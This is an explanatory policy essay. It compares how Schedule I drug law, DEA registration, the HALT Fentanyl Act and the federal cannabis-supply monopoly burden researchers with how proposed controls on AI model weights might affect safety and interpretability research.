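# Controlling dangerous AI models without choking safety research: lessons from Schedule I drugs

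## What Schedule I is, and what it means to control model weights

A rule that keeps something dangerous from the public can also keep it from the people trying to make it safer. United States drug law has had this problem since 1970, when Congress created Schedule I, the strictest category of controlled drugs. Schedule I now covers heroin, LSD, MDMA (ecstasy), psilocybin (the hallucinogen in "magic mushrooms") and most forms of cannabis. Scientists may study these drugs with federal permission, but many have complained for decades that the permission is slow to get and awkward to work under.

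Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises a similar difficulty. Some officials and legislators want to limit who can obtain the most capable AI models, for fear that a hostile user could adapt one to help design a biological weapon, for example. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, set out the case for and against such limits in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It listed slower research on AI safety among the drawbacks, including research on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. How much the people who write rules for AI can learn from half a century of drug regulation depends first on what the two kinds of law control.

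### The Controlled Substances Act

Congress began to regulate the domestic narcotics trade in earnest with the Harrison Narcotics Tax Act of 1914, and extended federal control to marijuana, depressants, stimulants and hallucinogens over the following decades. In 1970 it replaced nearly all of these laws with a single framework, the Controlled Substances Act. The Congressional Research Service explains in *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025) that lawmakers wanted to protect the public from the harm drugs do and keep drugs available for legitimate purposes.

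Two sets of provisions serve those aims. Under the registration provisions, manufacturers, pharmacists, doctors, researchers and others who work lawfully with controlled drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), keep records, and guard against diversion, the leak of drugs from lawful holders to unlawful users. The trafficking provisions make it a crime to produce, distribute or possess a controlled drug outside that system. Breaking the registration rules is generally not a crime, though a serious breach can bring a fine or a short prison sentence, while trafficking can bring a very long sentence.

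A drug's schedule determines how tightly the law controls it. Under the U.S. Code, *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 812*, Schedule I requires three findings: the drug has a high potential for abuse, it has no currently accepted medical use in treatment in the United States, and it lacks accepted safety for use under medical supervision. The other four schedules are progressively less strict.

| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use | Third finding | Examples |
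|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety under medical supervision | Heroin, LSD, psilocybin |
| II | High | Yes, perhaps with severe restrictions | Abuse may lead to severe dependence | Cocaine, fentanyl |
| III | Less than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Anabolic steroids |
| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | Limited dependence compared with III | Phenobarbital |
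| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | Limited dependence compared with IV | Preparations with a little codeine |

Drugs in both Schedule I and Schedule II have been found to have a high potential for abuse, but those in Schedule II also have an accepted medical use. This is why cocaine and fentanyl are in Schedule II while LSD is in Schedule I. A drug can therefore leave Schedule I without becoming less dangerous, if it gains an accepted medical use. But the evidence for such a use comes largely from clinical studies, and anyone who runs one in the United States must follow the Schedule I rules until the drug is moved out of that schedule.

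Drugs enter the schedules by several routes. Congress can add one by statute without any scientific finding, and it put LSD, psilocybin and marijuana on the original list. The DEA can add one by regulation, as it did with MDMA in the 1980s, but it first needs a scientific and medical evaluation from the health department, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out. The FDA's scientific findings bind the DEA, and if the FDA recommends against control, the DEA may not schedule the drug. In September 2026 the DEA proposed adding five more tryptamines, the chemical family that includes psilocybin, to Schedule I. Psychedelics Today's *Weekly Psychedelic Policy Briefing* (2026) linked one of them to a "breakthrough drug".

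In an emergency, the DEA can place a drug in Schedule I, but no other schedule, on 30 days' notice to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The order lasts up to two years, with a possible third. The DEA must consider the pattern of abuse and the risk to public health, but it doesn't have to make the usual finding about medical use, and the Act bars courts from reviewing the order. Moving a drug out of Schedule I tends to be slower. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2019 court case in which the plaintiffs documented an average wait of about nine years for a decision on a petition to reclassify a drug.

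Cannabis now falls under both Schedule I and Schedule III. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved FDA-approved marijuana products and those covered by a state medical licence to Schedule III, and set a hearing on whether to move the rest.

The Act's rule on possession matters most for research. Under the U.S. Code, *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 822*, people who hold a registration may possess, make or distribute a controlled drug only "to the extent authorized by their registration". The DEA calls this a closed system. For an ordinary prescription medicine, the manufacturer, distributor, doctor and pharmacy all hold registrations (or a specific exemption), and the patient needs only a prescription. The Act allows no prescriptions for Schedule I drugs. Knowingly possessing one is generally a federal crime, as the GAO, the audit office of Congress, notes in *DEA Should Improve its Religious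 Exemptions Petition Process for Psilocybin (Mushrooms)* (2024), and the main exception is government-approved research. A chemist who wants a few milligrams of psilocybin for research therefore needs a registration, just as a company that wants kilograms does, and getting one involves an application, security requirements and possible inspection.

The government also controls how much of each drug is available to study. Every year the DEA sets a national production quota for each drug in Schedules I and II and gives each manufacturer a share, on the theory that surplus stock invites diversion. The national quotas can be small, though they have to cover the whole country's research and industrial needs, exports and reserves. In November 2026 the DEA proposed raising that year's quota for psilocybin from 50,000 to 60,000 grams, citing manufacturers' interest in preparing doses for clinical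 trials, according to Psychedelics Today's *Psychedelic News Briefing* (2026). The quota for LSD stayed at 1,200 grams.

### Weights, and what a researcher can see

The AI counterpart of a controlled drug is a file of numbers called model weights, or parameters. A language model turns text into numbers, then uses billions of weights in many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. During training, the developer's software repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training text well. Anyone with the finished weights and enough computing power can run, inspect and alter the model without asking the developer. One common alteration is fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how the model behaves.

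An open-weight model, such as the small French language model Mistral 7B, is one whose weights anyone may download. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, stay on computers that their developers control. Outsiders use them through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send text and receive replies. Developers of open-weight models differ in how much else they make available and how well they document it, so the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, placed such models on a spectrum in its comments to NTIA.

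Most proposals for control concern frontier models, which are among the most capable, but each law or bill has to define which models it covers. One threshold NTIA discusses is 10 billion parameters, the minimum size for what it calls a dual-use foundation model. The image generators that people have used to make child sexual abuse material are well below that size, so a rule with this threshold would not cover them.

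What a researcher can learn about a model depends on the kind of access they have. A researcher with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access lets them read, and sometimes change, the model's weights and its internal activity (the numbers it computes as it runs).

Suppose a researcher types "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the model adds "Paris". With black-box access, the researcher can see this answer and test whether it changes when they rephrase the sentence, translate it or put a false statement in front of it. But they can only infer from the model's answers how it arrived at "Paris".

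With white-box access, the same researcher can record the internal activity at every layer. They can then run the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and copy the activity at one layer of that run into the same layer of the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the copied activity carried information about the location. If it doesn't, the researcher can try another layer. They can also edit the weights and check whether the model still answers "Paris".

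Some companies offer intermediate access, letting customers see the probabilities of the most likely next words or fine-tune a closed model on the company's machines without giving them the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it, while only the developer's staff and others the developer admits have that access to a closed model.

### Five things a law on models can control

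A law that controls model weights can apply to training, possession, transfer, publication or use, and each kind of control affects researchers differently.

Training produces a model's weights, and a government could require a licence for any training run above a certain amount of computing power. A broadly worded rule would also cover fine-tuning. University laboratories train small models from scratch and fine-tune larger ones built by others, but almost none can afford to train a frontier model.

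Possession means having a copy of the weights on a machine one controls. A laboratory therefore possesses weights when a student downloads an open-weight model to one of its machines. A licence for firms that receive weights is the option in NTIA's survey closest to the DEA's registration.

Transfer means passing a copy to a particular recipient. Laboratories do this routinely when they send a model to a collaborator at another university or load it onto rented computers. Export controls are the familiar example of restrictions on transfer.

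Publishing a model's weights lets anyone download them. A government could forbid publication of some models' weights, require an agency to approve the licence terms first, or require a staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step as it learns how people use the model. Laboratories publish weights too, often alongside a paper, so that others can check the result.

Use means running the model, either from one's own copy or through a company's service, and every laboratory that studies models does this. A law can control use by limiting access to APIs and websites, or by specifying who may ask the model questions, fine-tune it, or build it into a product.

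A university laboratory that works with open-weight models therefore does all five, though it trains models only on a modest scale. A laboratory that studies only closed models through an API may only use them. Restricting one activity can also prevent others. If a law only forbids companies to publish the weights of their best models, laboratories may still legally possess those weights but can't download them, so they could lose white-box access to new frontier models. Congress took a broader approach with Schedule I. It prohibited production, distribution and possession together, then allowed people with a registration to do some of each.

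### Three complaints about Schedule I

Scientists who object to Schedule I tend to make at least one of three complaints, and each may have a counterpart in controlling AI models.

The *licensing burden* is the time, money and paperwork researchers need to get and keep permission to study a controlled item. *Control of supply* is the power of the government, or a supplier it has approved, to decide what material researchers with permission can get, how much and from whom. The *chilling effect* is lawful research that nobody attempts because of cost, delay, stigma or fear of penalties.

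People often conflate the licensing burden of Schedule I with its chilling effect on research. Nora Volkow described both at once when she said, as director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, the main federal funder of research on drug use, that Schedule I puts researchers off because the process is "just much more cumbersome than doing studies with other substances" (R Street Institute, *How a Drug's Schedule I Status Restricts Research*).

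The three problems need different remedies, though. A shorter application form would lighten the licensing burden, but it would do little for a scientist who is already registered and can't get a usable sample. The equivalent in AI would be a researcher with a government licence to study a frontier model whose developer won't share the weights. The chilling effect is harder to measure than the other two, because an agency can count the applications it receives and the days it takes to answer them, but it has no record of studies that nobody proposed.

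## Registering to study a Schedule I drug

Suppose a psychiatrist at a university wants to test whether psilocybin helps people with depression. Before she can order the drug, she needs approval from her university, her state, the FDA and the DEA.

### One application from start to finish

The psychiatrist first writes a protocol that sets out what the study will test, on whom, at what dose and with what precautions. Her university's institutional review board, a committee that judges the ethics of research on people, must approve it. (A study on rats would go to a separate committee on animal care.) According to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, institutional review boards often take extra time over Schedule I studies and may be reluctant to permit them at all.

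She also needs authorisation from her state, and the requirements vary by state. Because she plans to give an unapproved drug to people, she has to file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA. It takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA orders a hold. A researcher who works only with cells or animals does not need an IND.

Next she applies to the DEA on Form 225. GAO's *Drug Control* (2024) describes the process. Her application lists her qualifications, the drug, the amount she wants and every place where she will use it. The DEA also expects to see the ethics approval, the IND, the source of the drug and the plans for storing it. One DEA office receives the application and another checks that it's complete. If anything is missing, the application goes no further until she supplies it.

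The DEA then sends the application to the FDA, which decides whether the psychiatrist is qualified and whether her protocol has scientific merit. The FDA therefore reviews a clinical study twice, once to protect the volunteers and once on the DEA's behalf. Meanwhile, the local DEA office inspects her building and checks the background of everyone who will handle the drug. Storage is a large part of the inspection. R Street notes that a safe for Schedule I drugs must weigh at least 750 pounds unless the laboratory fixes it to the floor or a wall.

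Once the FDA has reported back, the DEA investigator assigned to the case approves or denies the application. The DEA can refuse an applicant who has lied on the form, has a felony drug conviction, has lost a state licence or is barred from certain federal health programmes. It can also refuse an applicant whose past acts make the registration "inconsistent with the public interest", a ground that leaves it more room for judgement.

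If the DEA approves, the psychiatrist can order psilocybin on the special order form for Schedule I and II drugs. She has to keep an inventory, admit inspectors and renew her registration every year, which cost $296 in 2023.

Her permission covers a particular protocol, drug and place, so changing any of them can require her to apply to the DEA again. To run a different study with the same psilocybin, she needs approval for the new protocol. To add LSD, she has to apply to modify her registration, and before 2025 that could lead to another inspection of the same laboratory. A second building used for the study traditionally needed its own registration.

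Studying a Schedule II drug involves fewer requirements. A scientist who studies cocaine also registers with the DEA, keeps an inventory and stores the drug securely, and still needs an IND to give it to people. But the DEA doesn't send her protocol to the FDA for a review of its merits, and her registration isn't tied to one study. The psychiatrist faces the extra review because psilocybin, unlike cocaine, has no accepted medical use, though her study might help establish one.

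### How long it takes, and how many people do it

R Street puts the average wait for DEA approval at 95 days from receipt of a complete application. In the same publication, it gives the duration of a DEA research licence as 3 to 14 months, which is easy to mistake for a waiting time.

The 95 days don't include the time needed to assemble the application or get through the ethics board and the state. They also may not include the DEA's wait for applicants to send missing information, which officials told GAO is usually the longest delay in the agency's process. GAO gave no average of its own for research applications, but it did publish the number of registrations, which the DEA supplied.

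| Fiscal year | New registrations, all Schedule I drugs | New, psilocybin | Active registrations, all Schedule I drugs | Active, psilocybin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 153 | 4 | 693 | 32 |
| 2019 | 189 | 11 | 820 | 47 |
| 2020 | 113 | 16 | 832 | 65 |
| 2021 | 120 | 26 | 804 | 100 |
| 2022 | 134 | 39 | 819 | 148 |
| 2023 (first half) | 71 | 28 | 842 | 181 |

Total active registrations grew by 149 from 2018 to 2023, and psilocybin accounted for all of the net increase. Active registrations for all other Schedule I drugs combined rose from 661 in 2018 to a peak of 773 in 2019, but were back at 661 in 2023.

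These figures are evidence against the strongest version of the complaint, that registration makes research impossible. Psilocybin registrations rose more than fivefold in about five years under the old rules, once scientists and funders took an interest in the drug. But the table includes only successful applicants, and it doesn't show why research on the other drugs failed to grow.

According to R Street, in 2019 the DEA had approved 750 researchers to study Schedule I drugs and 8,079 to study drugs in Schedules II to V, although the two groups contain roughly similar numbers of substances (more than 250 and about 300). The rules must explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it, because the lower schedules include ordinary medicines and anaesthetics such as ketamine, which many laboratories use on animals without studying the drug itself.

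Nora Volkow of the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) is the best-known scientist to describe the chilling effect. Volkow, who does research on human subjects, said at a forum in December 2021, "I always hesitate to go into doing research with Schedule I drugs", according to Marijuana Moment's *Top Federal Drug Official Personally Hesitates To Study Marijuana*. She said that approval takes much longer for these drugs and the work costs more, and that scientists with NIDA grants tell her the same. She later repeated the point at a National Academies meeting on psychedelics, Marijuana Moment reported.

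Her reluctance is telling because few scientists are better placed to get through the paperwork. If the head of the main federal funder hesitates, a junior researcher with no administrative staff has more reason to. But she described a general reluctance and didn't name a study she had dropped.

### What researchers told GAO, and how the DEA replied

GAO interviewed two universities and two research institutes that sponsor psilocybin research. GAO acknowledges that these four organisations can't represent everyone who studies Schedule I drugs, but their complaints were specific enough for the DEA to answer.

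A large university objected that getting a separate licence for each building in a study was redundant and time-consuming. DEA officials replied that moving a drug between locations is a security risk. But the DEA had already been part of a federal working group that recommended letting researchers work at several sites on a single campus, according to a 2021 GAO report.

Another organisation said that the detailed requirements took up staff time and caused delays without doing much to prevent misuse. The DEA answered that it asks only for documents a researcher should already have. That is a fair reply to the complaint that the form is hard to fill in, but it doesn't address duplication, because another agency or committee has usually reviewed those existing documents.

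The other two complaints were about communication. One researcher said emails to DEA headquarters bounced or went unanswered, while the DEA said staff regularly monitor the inbox for Schedule I research and reply swiftly. A sponsor said a researcher couldn't get help from the DEA with an order form. The DEA wouldn't discuss the matter with the sponsor, so the sponsor and researcher had to work through the form over a shared screen. The DEA said it deals directly with registered researchers for privacy reasons, though researchers can authorize it to speak to someone else.

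The same organisations also praised parts of the process. One found the FDA friendly and helpful and thought its requirements were appropriate for keeping volunteers safe. Another said its local DEA office responded quickly. A third said the inventory rules weren't too burdensome, because any research laboratory should keep such records. These researchers were mostly annoyed by having to get the same thing approved several times, or by being unable to find out what the DEA wanted. They complained less about having to guard the drug itself.

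### The DEA's reasons, and the missing evidence on diversion

The DEA says the rules protect against diversion, which it blames for many of the problems of drug abuse. Inspections and background checks let it find a weak lock or a risky employee before the drug arrives.

This is plausible, but there seems to be no published count of how often drugs have leaked from Schedule I research. GAO reported the DEA's reasoning without one, and the closest figures in its report are for criminal investigations. The DEA closed 13,889 investigations into Schedule I drugs between fiscal years 2018 and 2023, and psilocybin was the main drug in 24 of them. Those figures would count a theft from a laboratory the same way as a crop of mushrooms grown at home. They also undercount psilocybin cases, because the DEA records each case only under the drug it considers harshest.

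A low rate of diversion could mean that the safes and inspections work, or that very few scientists would ever sell their samples. One way to find out is to compare Schedule I laboratories with Schedule II ones, which hold cocaine and fentanyl without the FDA's review of each protocol. If that review prevented theft, more drugs should go missing from Schedule II laboratories than from comparable Schedule I ones. The DEA is well placed to make the comparison, but it doesn't appear to have published one.

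Even without those figures, some of the rules address diversion more directly than others. A heavy safe makes a drug harder to steal, and an inventory makes a theft easier to notice. A review of a study's scientific merit does nothing to prevent diversion, except perhaps by exposing an applicant who has no real study in mind.

### Two repairs for cannabis

For years, cannabis researchers had to pass a review that other scientists didn't. At a congressional hearing, Representative Gerald Connolly said that cannabis studies needed additional approval from NIDA and its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (AlterNet, 2014). Volkow confirmed that human studies of heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine did not go through this process. Heroin was also in Schedule I, so the schedule alone couldn't explain the difference.

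In June 2015 the health department abolished the extra review for studies without federal funding because it overlapped with the FDA's. This was the simplest of the reforms, since no agency had to build a new procedure or meet a deadline. Researchers still had to register with the DEA and buy from the only authorised supplier, and Volkow was complaining about both requirements six years later.

Congress went further with the Medical Marijuana and Cannabidiol Research Expansion Act, which became law in December 2022. The Act gives the DEA 60 days to approve a complete application or ask for more information, and 30 days to decide once the information arrives. If the FDA or a federal agency that funds research has already reviewed the protocol, the applicant can rely on that review. Researchers can revise an approved protocol without going back to the DEA, provided they don't change the amount,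 type or source of the drug or how they store or administer it.

The Act therefore dealt with two of the main grievances, repeated review and open-ended waiting, but only for cannabis. A scientist who wanted to study psilocybin, LSD or MDMA still had to use the old procedure. Complaints about cannabis research continued too. In 2025 a group of scientists who had run a federally funded clinical study called for moving cannabis to Schedule III, more federal money and easier access to approved cannabis, Marijuana Moment reported. Faster registration does little about funding or access.

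### The HALT Fentanyl Act

The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), or HALT Fentanyl Act, changed the procedure for registering to study any Schedule I drug and made Schedule I much larger. President Trump signed it on July 16, 2025.

The expansion concerned chemical relatives of fentanyl, an opioid so strong that tiny amounts can kill. Illicit chemists could alter the molecule slightly to make a drug that wasn't yet on any schedule. The government had responded with a temporary order covering the whole class, which Congress extended several times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances*. The new law made this control permanent. It lists five ways of modifying fentanyl, such as replacing one of its rings with another, and places in Schedule I any substance that differs from fentanyl in one or more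 of these ways, unless the government has scheduled it separately. This applies even to substances nobody has tested or made. The Attorney General may publish a list of examples, but substances missing from the list are still illegal if they fit the definition.

Class scheduling stops traffickers from evading the law with new variants of a drug, but it also covers compounds whose effects nobody knows. R Street points out that naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, is chemically similar to morphine, so a drug's structure doesn't reliably predict its effects. A chemist looking for a new overdose antidote among fentanyl-related compounds now needs a Schedule I registration to begin. UCLA's *The HALT Fentanyl Act and Impact on Research* warns the university's scientists that possessing these substances without a registration is illegal, even if they obtained or made them before the law took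 effect.

The research provisions work mainly by replacing applications with notices.

| What the researcher wants to do | New procedure | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Begin an eligible Schedule I study, with a research registration for Schedule I or II | Send the DEA a notice | Work may start 30 days after the researcher sends it |
| Begin an eligible study without such a registration | Send a notice, which counts as an application | The DEA must register the researcher or start proceedings to refuse within 45 days |
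| Add a colleague at the same institution | Name the colleague and take responsibility for their handling of the drug | The DEA has 30 days to refuse |
| Work in several buildings | Use one registration for sites that the same institution controls in one city or county | The researcher must tell the DEA before using each site |
| Add a drug from the same schedule or a less strict one | Apply as before, but without a compulsory new inspection | None |
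| Continue a study after the drug enters Schedule I | Apply and carry on in the meantime, if already registered for another Schedule I drug | The researcher must apply within 90 days |

The notice is short. In it, the researcher names the drug and the quantity, and shows that the study is eligible and that state law allows her to do the work. If she later needs more of the drug, she sends a second notice confirming that the research is still within the scope of the first. Registered researchers may also make small amounts of a drug for their own studies, though the Act doesn't specify how small, and they may not grow marijuana.

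To be eligible for the notice procedure, a study must have an IND in effect or be funded or carried out by one of three federal departments: Health and Human Services, Defense, or Veterans Affairs. In most of these cases, the FDA or a government funder has already examined the research. The psychiatrist with the psilocybin trial would qualify through her IND. A pharmacologist who tests a new psychedelic on rats with money from a private foundation would have to go through the full application. Such early laboratory work often comes before a drug has an IND, and R Street notes that the federal government restricts funding for research that promotes the legalisation of a Schedule I drug. The Act therefore gives the least help to some of the researchers who have the most trouble finding support.

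Those who do qualify could have a much shorter wait, since a limit of 30 or 45 days is less than half the 95-day average that R Street reports. The DEA would no longer approve each protocol in advance, but it would still know who had which drug, where and how much, and it could still inspect whenever it thought necessary. If the DEA decides to handle applications for one drug differently from others in the same schedule, the Act also requires it to publish the procedure and explain the difference. This looks like a response to the history of cannabis research.

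### Rules that haven't appeared

Congress gave the Attorney General six months, until January 16, 2026, to issue rules for carrying out the Act. To save time, it allowed interim rules that would take effect on publication, with public comment afterwards. The Act's changes applied from the day it was signed, whether or not the rules were ready, so in principle researchers have been able to use the new procedure since July 2025.

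In practice, they have had trouble finding out how. The deadline passed without any rules. In February, BrainFutures' *The HALT Fentanyl Act* (2026), a guide for researchers by a nonprofit that campaigns for better access, reported that the DEA had issued no guidance either. Scientists didn't know where to send a notice or in what form. The Act requires the DEA to accept notices electronically, but the guide identified no way to submit them electronically.

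One researcher tried anyway, according to *U.S. Attorney General Misses Legal Deadline to Issue HALT Fentanyl Research Guidelines* (2026), from Students for Sensible Drug Policy (SSDP). The group opposed the class ban on fentanyl's relatives but supported the research provisions. The researcher, a member of its science committee, already had a Schedule II registration. The laboratory sent the Attorney General a notice and, to be safe, also filed an ordinary application. It never received a reply to the notice, and local DEA officers seemed largely unfamiliar with the law. This is a single unnamed case from a group that had taken a position on the law, but it is what one would expect if the agency had given its field offices no instructions.

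The laboratory's caution is understandable. Under the 30-day procedure, a researcher who has sent a valid notice and waited may begin without an answer from the DEA. That ought to protect her from delays at the DEA, but few universities will want to rely on an unanswered letter when a mistake about the law could lead to prosecution. The researcher also has to persuade a supplier to ship the drug. For studies already under way when a drug enters Schedule I, the Act says that a copy of the application is enough proof for the supplier. It doesn't say the same about the 30-day notice.

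By July 2026 the delay was drawing complaints from members of Congress. Senators Martin Heinrich and Bill Cassidy, who had led the bill, joined Senator Angus King in asking the acting Attorney General when the rules would come, whether an electronic portal existed and whether anyone had trained DEA staff. They wanted answers by July 31, according to *Heinrich, Cassidy, King Press DOJ on Status of Bipartisan HALT Fentanyl Act*, from Heinrich's office. Representative Steve Cohen also wrote to the Justice Department and the DEA, saying that the lack of regulations had "harmed and hampered" research, according to his office.

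SSDP's *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* (2026) reported that members who had tried the new procedure were still getting no help. Alaina Jaster, a neuropharmacologist who chairs the group's science committee, spoke about the law at a psychedelics research conference in February 2026. Several people there had never heard of the law.

The DEA had still not published the rules by December 4, 2026. None of the entries from June to early December in its running list of rules and notices carries out the research provisions. The agency worked on other rules in those months, placing or proposing to place more than a dozen substances in Schedule I and finishing a rule that changed the term "narcotic treatment program" to "opioid treatment program". A rule on religious exemptions also stalled. DEA officials told GAO that they began drafting it in 2019, and in 2024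 they still had no date for proposing it.

At least one part of the Act is in use without general rules. In May 2026 the DEA (2026) permanently placed CUMYL-PEGACLONE, a synthetic drug that acts like cannabis, in Schedule I. Scientists already studying it who held another Schedule I registration could continue if they applied within 90 days, according to PolicyRisk's *DEA Bans Bizarre Chemical*. This was probably the easiest provision to put into effect, because the DEA could write it into an order it was issuing anyway. The notice procedure, by contrast, needs an address, staff who know how to handle a notice, and suppliers who will accept one as proof. Until those exist, the psychiatrist's safest course is still to file the full application.

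## Research cannabis: one supplier until 2021, and rescheduling in 2026

A scientist registered to possess a drug still has to find someone who can lawfully sell it to her. For about half a century, the University of Mississippi was the only source of cannabis grown in the United States for research.

### One grower, and a treaty

The university began growing cannabis for the government in 1968, under a contract with the National Institute of Mental Health. NIDA, founded in 1974, took over the contract and supplied the harvest to researchers. Other institutions could bid when the contract came up for renewal, but Mississippi kept it. A grower also needs a DEA registration as a manufacturer, and for research cannabis the DEA would register only the holder of NIDA's contract.

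The DEA based this policy partly on the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 treaty that the United States joined in 1967. The DEA's order on cannabis, *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), lists what the treaty requires of a country that allows cannabis farming. The government must license the growers, specify the land they may use and cap the amount they grow. It must also buy every crop and monopolise the wholesale trade. For decades the DEA held that complying meant having a single grower under federal contract.

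The treaty requires a single wholesale buyer, but that doesn't obviously limit the number of growers, since a government can buy from several farms. The DEA nevertheless kept to its view until 2016, and used it against the best-known attempt to set up a second grower.

Lyle Craker, a professor of plant science at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, applied to the DEA in 2001 to grow cannabis for researchers. His sponsor was the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS), a nonprofit that wanted to turn cannabis into a prescription medicine. MAPS disliked the quality of the Mississippi crop and also needed cannabis it could eventually sell. The FDA expects a developer to test the product it intends to sell, but NIDA supplied cannabis only for research, so trials using NIDA's cannabis would produce evidence for a product the developer couldn't market.

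The DEA moved to refuse the application in 2004. After hearings, an administrative law judge, Mary Ellen Bittner, recommended in 2007 that the agency grant it. Her recommendation wasn't binding, and in January 2009 the DEA's deputy administrator, Michele Leonhart, rejected it. Leonhart cited the treaty and found that researchers already had an adequate supply, which NIDA provided at cost or free. Her reasoning about supply mostly concerned quantity and price, but a large, cheap stock is little use to a scientist who needs a different product. She also said Craker could bid for the Mississippi contract if he wanted to grow cannabis. A federal appeals court upheld her decision in 2013, twelve years after Craker applied.

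In August 2016 the DEA dropped the one-grower policy and invited applications, but it approved none for nearly five years, partly for legal reasons. In 2018 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, concluded that the Mississippi arrangement itself violated the treaty that had been one reason for the DEA's rejection of Craker. The treaty calls for one agency to run the whole system, but the DEA licensed the grower while NIDA managed the contract, and neither took physical possession of the crop.

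### What the government grew and what people bought

While the monopoly lasted, nearly every American laboratory study of how cannabis affects people used NIDA's supply. *Compromised External Validity* (Vergara, Bidwell and colleagues, 2017) checked how closely that supply resembled the cannabis on sale in states that had legalised it. It compared the figures NIDA had published for its varieties as of November 2015 with results from 2,980 samples that Steep Hill, a commercial laboratory, had tested in Denver, Oakland, Sacramento and Seattle in 2013 and 2014.

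NIDA's varieties averaged about 5% THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis, while the Seattle samples averaged 19%. Across the four cities, the federal product had 27% to 35% as much THC as the commercial samples. It also had less CBD, which doesn't intoxicate and may reduce some of THC's effects. NIDA's CBD varieties averaged 6%, against nearly 13% in Sacramento. But the federal cannabis had 11 to 23 times as much cannabinol. This compound forms as THC breaks down, so the higher levels suggest that the federal cannabis was older or that NIDA stored it less carefully.

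The federal supply was also less varied. Dispensaries in Oakland and Sacramento sold cannabis chemically similar to NIDA's varieties, but also much that NIDA couldn't supply. As of May 2016, NIDA offered no edibles or concentrates for research, although shops in Colorado alone sold about 650,000 edible units a month.

The comparison is imperfect because NIDA and Steep Hill measured their cannabis with different methods, the commercial samples came only from growers and shops that chose Steep Hill, and some of the paper's authors worked for the company. Still, differences in equipment are unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold difference in THC. Vergara and colleagues add that the varieties NIDA supplied before 2012 were far weaker, so the gap is even wider for older research.

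Anna Schwabe and colleagues at the University of Northern Colorado compared cannabis samples at ten places in the plant's DNA. The federal samples grouped with hemp, which farmers grow for fibre and seed, rather than with the varieties sold in dispensaries. But the study included very few federal samples, and ancestry is a poor guide to how a plant affects people, so the chemical evidence matters more.

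Neither study tested whether research on NIDA's cannabis had reached wrong conclusions. The reason to suspect that it had is the difference in dose. Impairment of driving and thinking tends to increase with THC, so an experiment with 5% cannabis may underestimate the harm from a 19% product, and it could underestimate a medical benefit for the same reason. A sole supplier decides what the researchers who depend on it can study, as does the developer of a closed AI model.

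### The trial in veterans

Suzanne Sisley, a physician in Arizona, led the trial that critics of the monopoly cite most often. MAPS sponsored the trial, which tested smoked cannabis in veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The FDA cleared it in 2011, but no veteran received cannabis until 2017. In between, Sisley had to get further federal approvals, wait for suitable cannabis and find a new site after losing her university post.

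*The short-term impact of 3 smoked cannabis preparations versus placebo* (Bonn-Miller, Sisley and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of the trial, which randomly assigned 80 veterans to cannabis high in THC, high in CBD or high in both, or to a placebo with almost none of either. Neither the veterans nor the staff treating them knew who had which. For three weeks the veterans could smoke up to 1.8 grams a day, and then a clinician scored their symptoms on a scale from 0 to 80. After a two-week break, 74 of them tried a second kind of cannabis, but the main comparison used only the first round.

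All four groups improved. A later review, *Efficacy, effectiveness and safety of medical cannabis in PTSD*, reports average improvements of roughly 8 to 15 points. The high-THC group improved most, but no group did significantly better than placebo.

NIDA had described its strongest batch as about 12% THC. An independent laboratory in Phoenix tested it twice and found 9%. A veteran who smoked the daily maximum would therefore have used cannabis containing about 160 milligrams of THC instead of 216. Based on Vergara and colleagues' figures, the same weight of average Seattle cannabis would have contained about 340 milligrams.

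The trial was also very small, so the supplier may not be to blame for the negative result. Bonn-Miller and colleagues calculated that 19 people per group would give them an 82% chance of detecting a modest effect of 0.4 standard deviations. This looks like a mistake, because the standard formula for a direct comparison of two groups of that size gives less than a one-in-four chance. The 82% figure is about right only for a much larger effect. The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit however strong the cannabis was.

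A Canadian trial shows that better cannabis doesn't guarantee a better study. In *A small clinical trial of vaporized cannabis for PTSD*, Walsh, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) argued that unsuitable cannabis had limited earlier research, so they used a commercial variety. Only five people completed the trial, too few to analyse the effect of the placebo. Among the PTSD trials in the review that measured symptoms against a placebo, just one found a significant benefit, a reduction in nightmares. It had ten participants and used nabilone, a synthetic drug that resembles THC, rather than farmed cannabis.

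### After the monopoly

The DEA issued its final rule for new growers in December 2020. To satisfy the treaty, the agency buys each registered grower's crop, sells it to researchers and other registered buyers, sets the prices and charges the grower a fee. It registered the first new growers in 2021, including Biopharmaceutical Research Company in California, Groff North America Hemplex in Pennsylvania and Sisley's Scottsdale Research Institute.

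The DEA doesn't appear to publish these growers' sales, so it is hard to tell how much they have supplied. It raised the national production quota for cannabis from 3.2 million grams in 2022 to nearly 6.7 million in 2023, but the quota is a maximum, and growers may have produced much less. In 2026 the law firm Hogan Lovells still described researchers as having access to "only a very limited number of federally authorized cannabis suppliers" in *Federal marijuana rescheduling arrives*.

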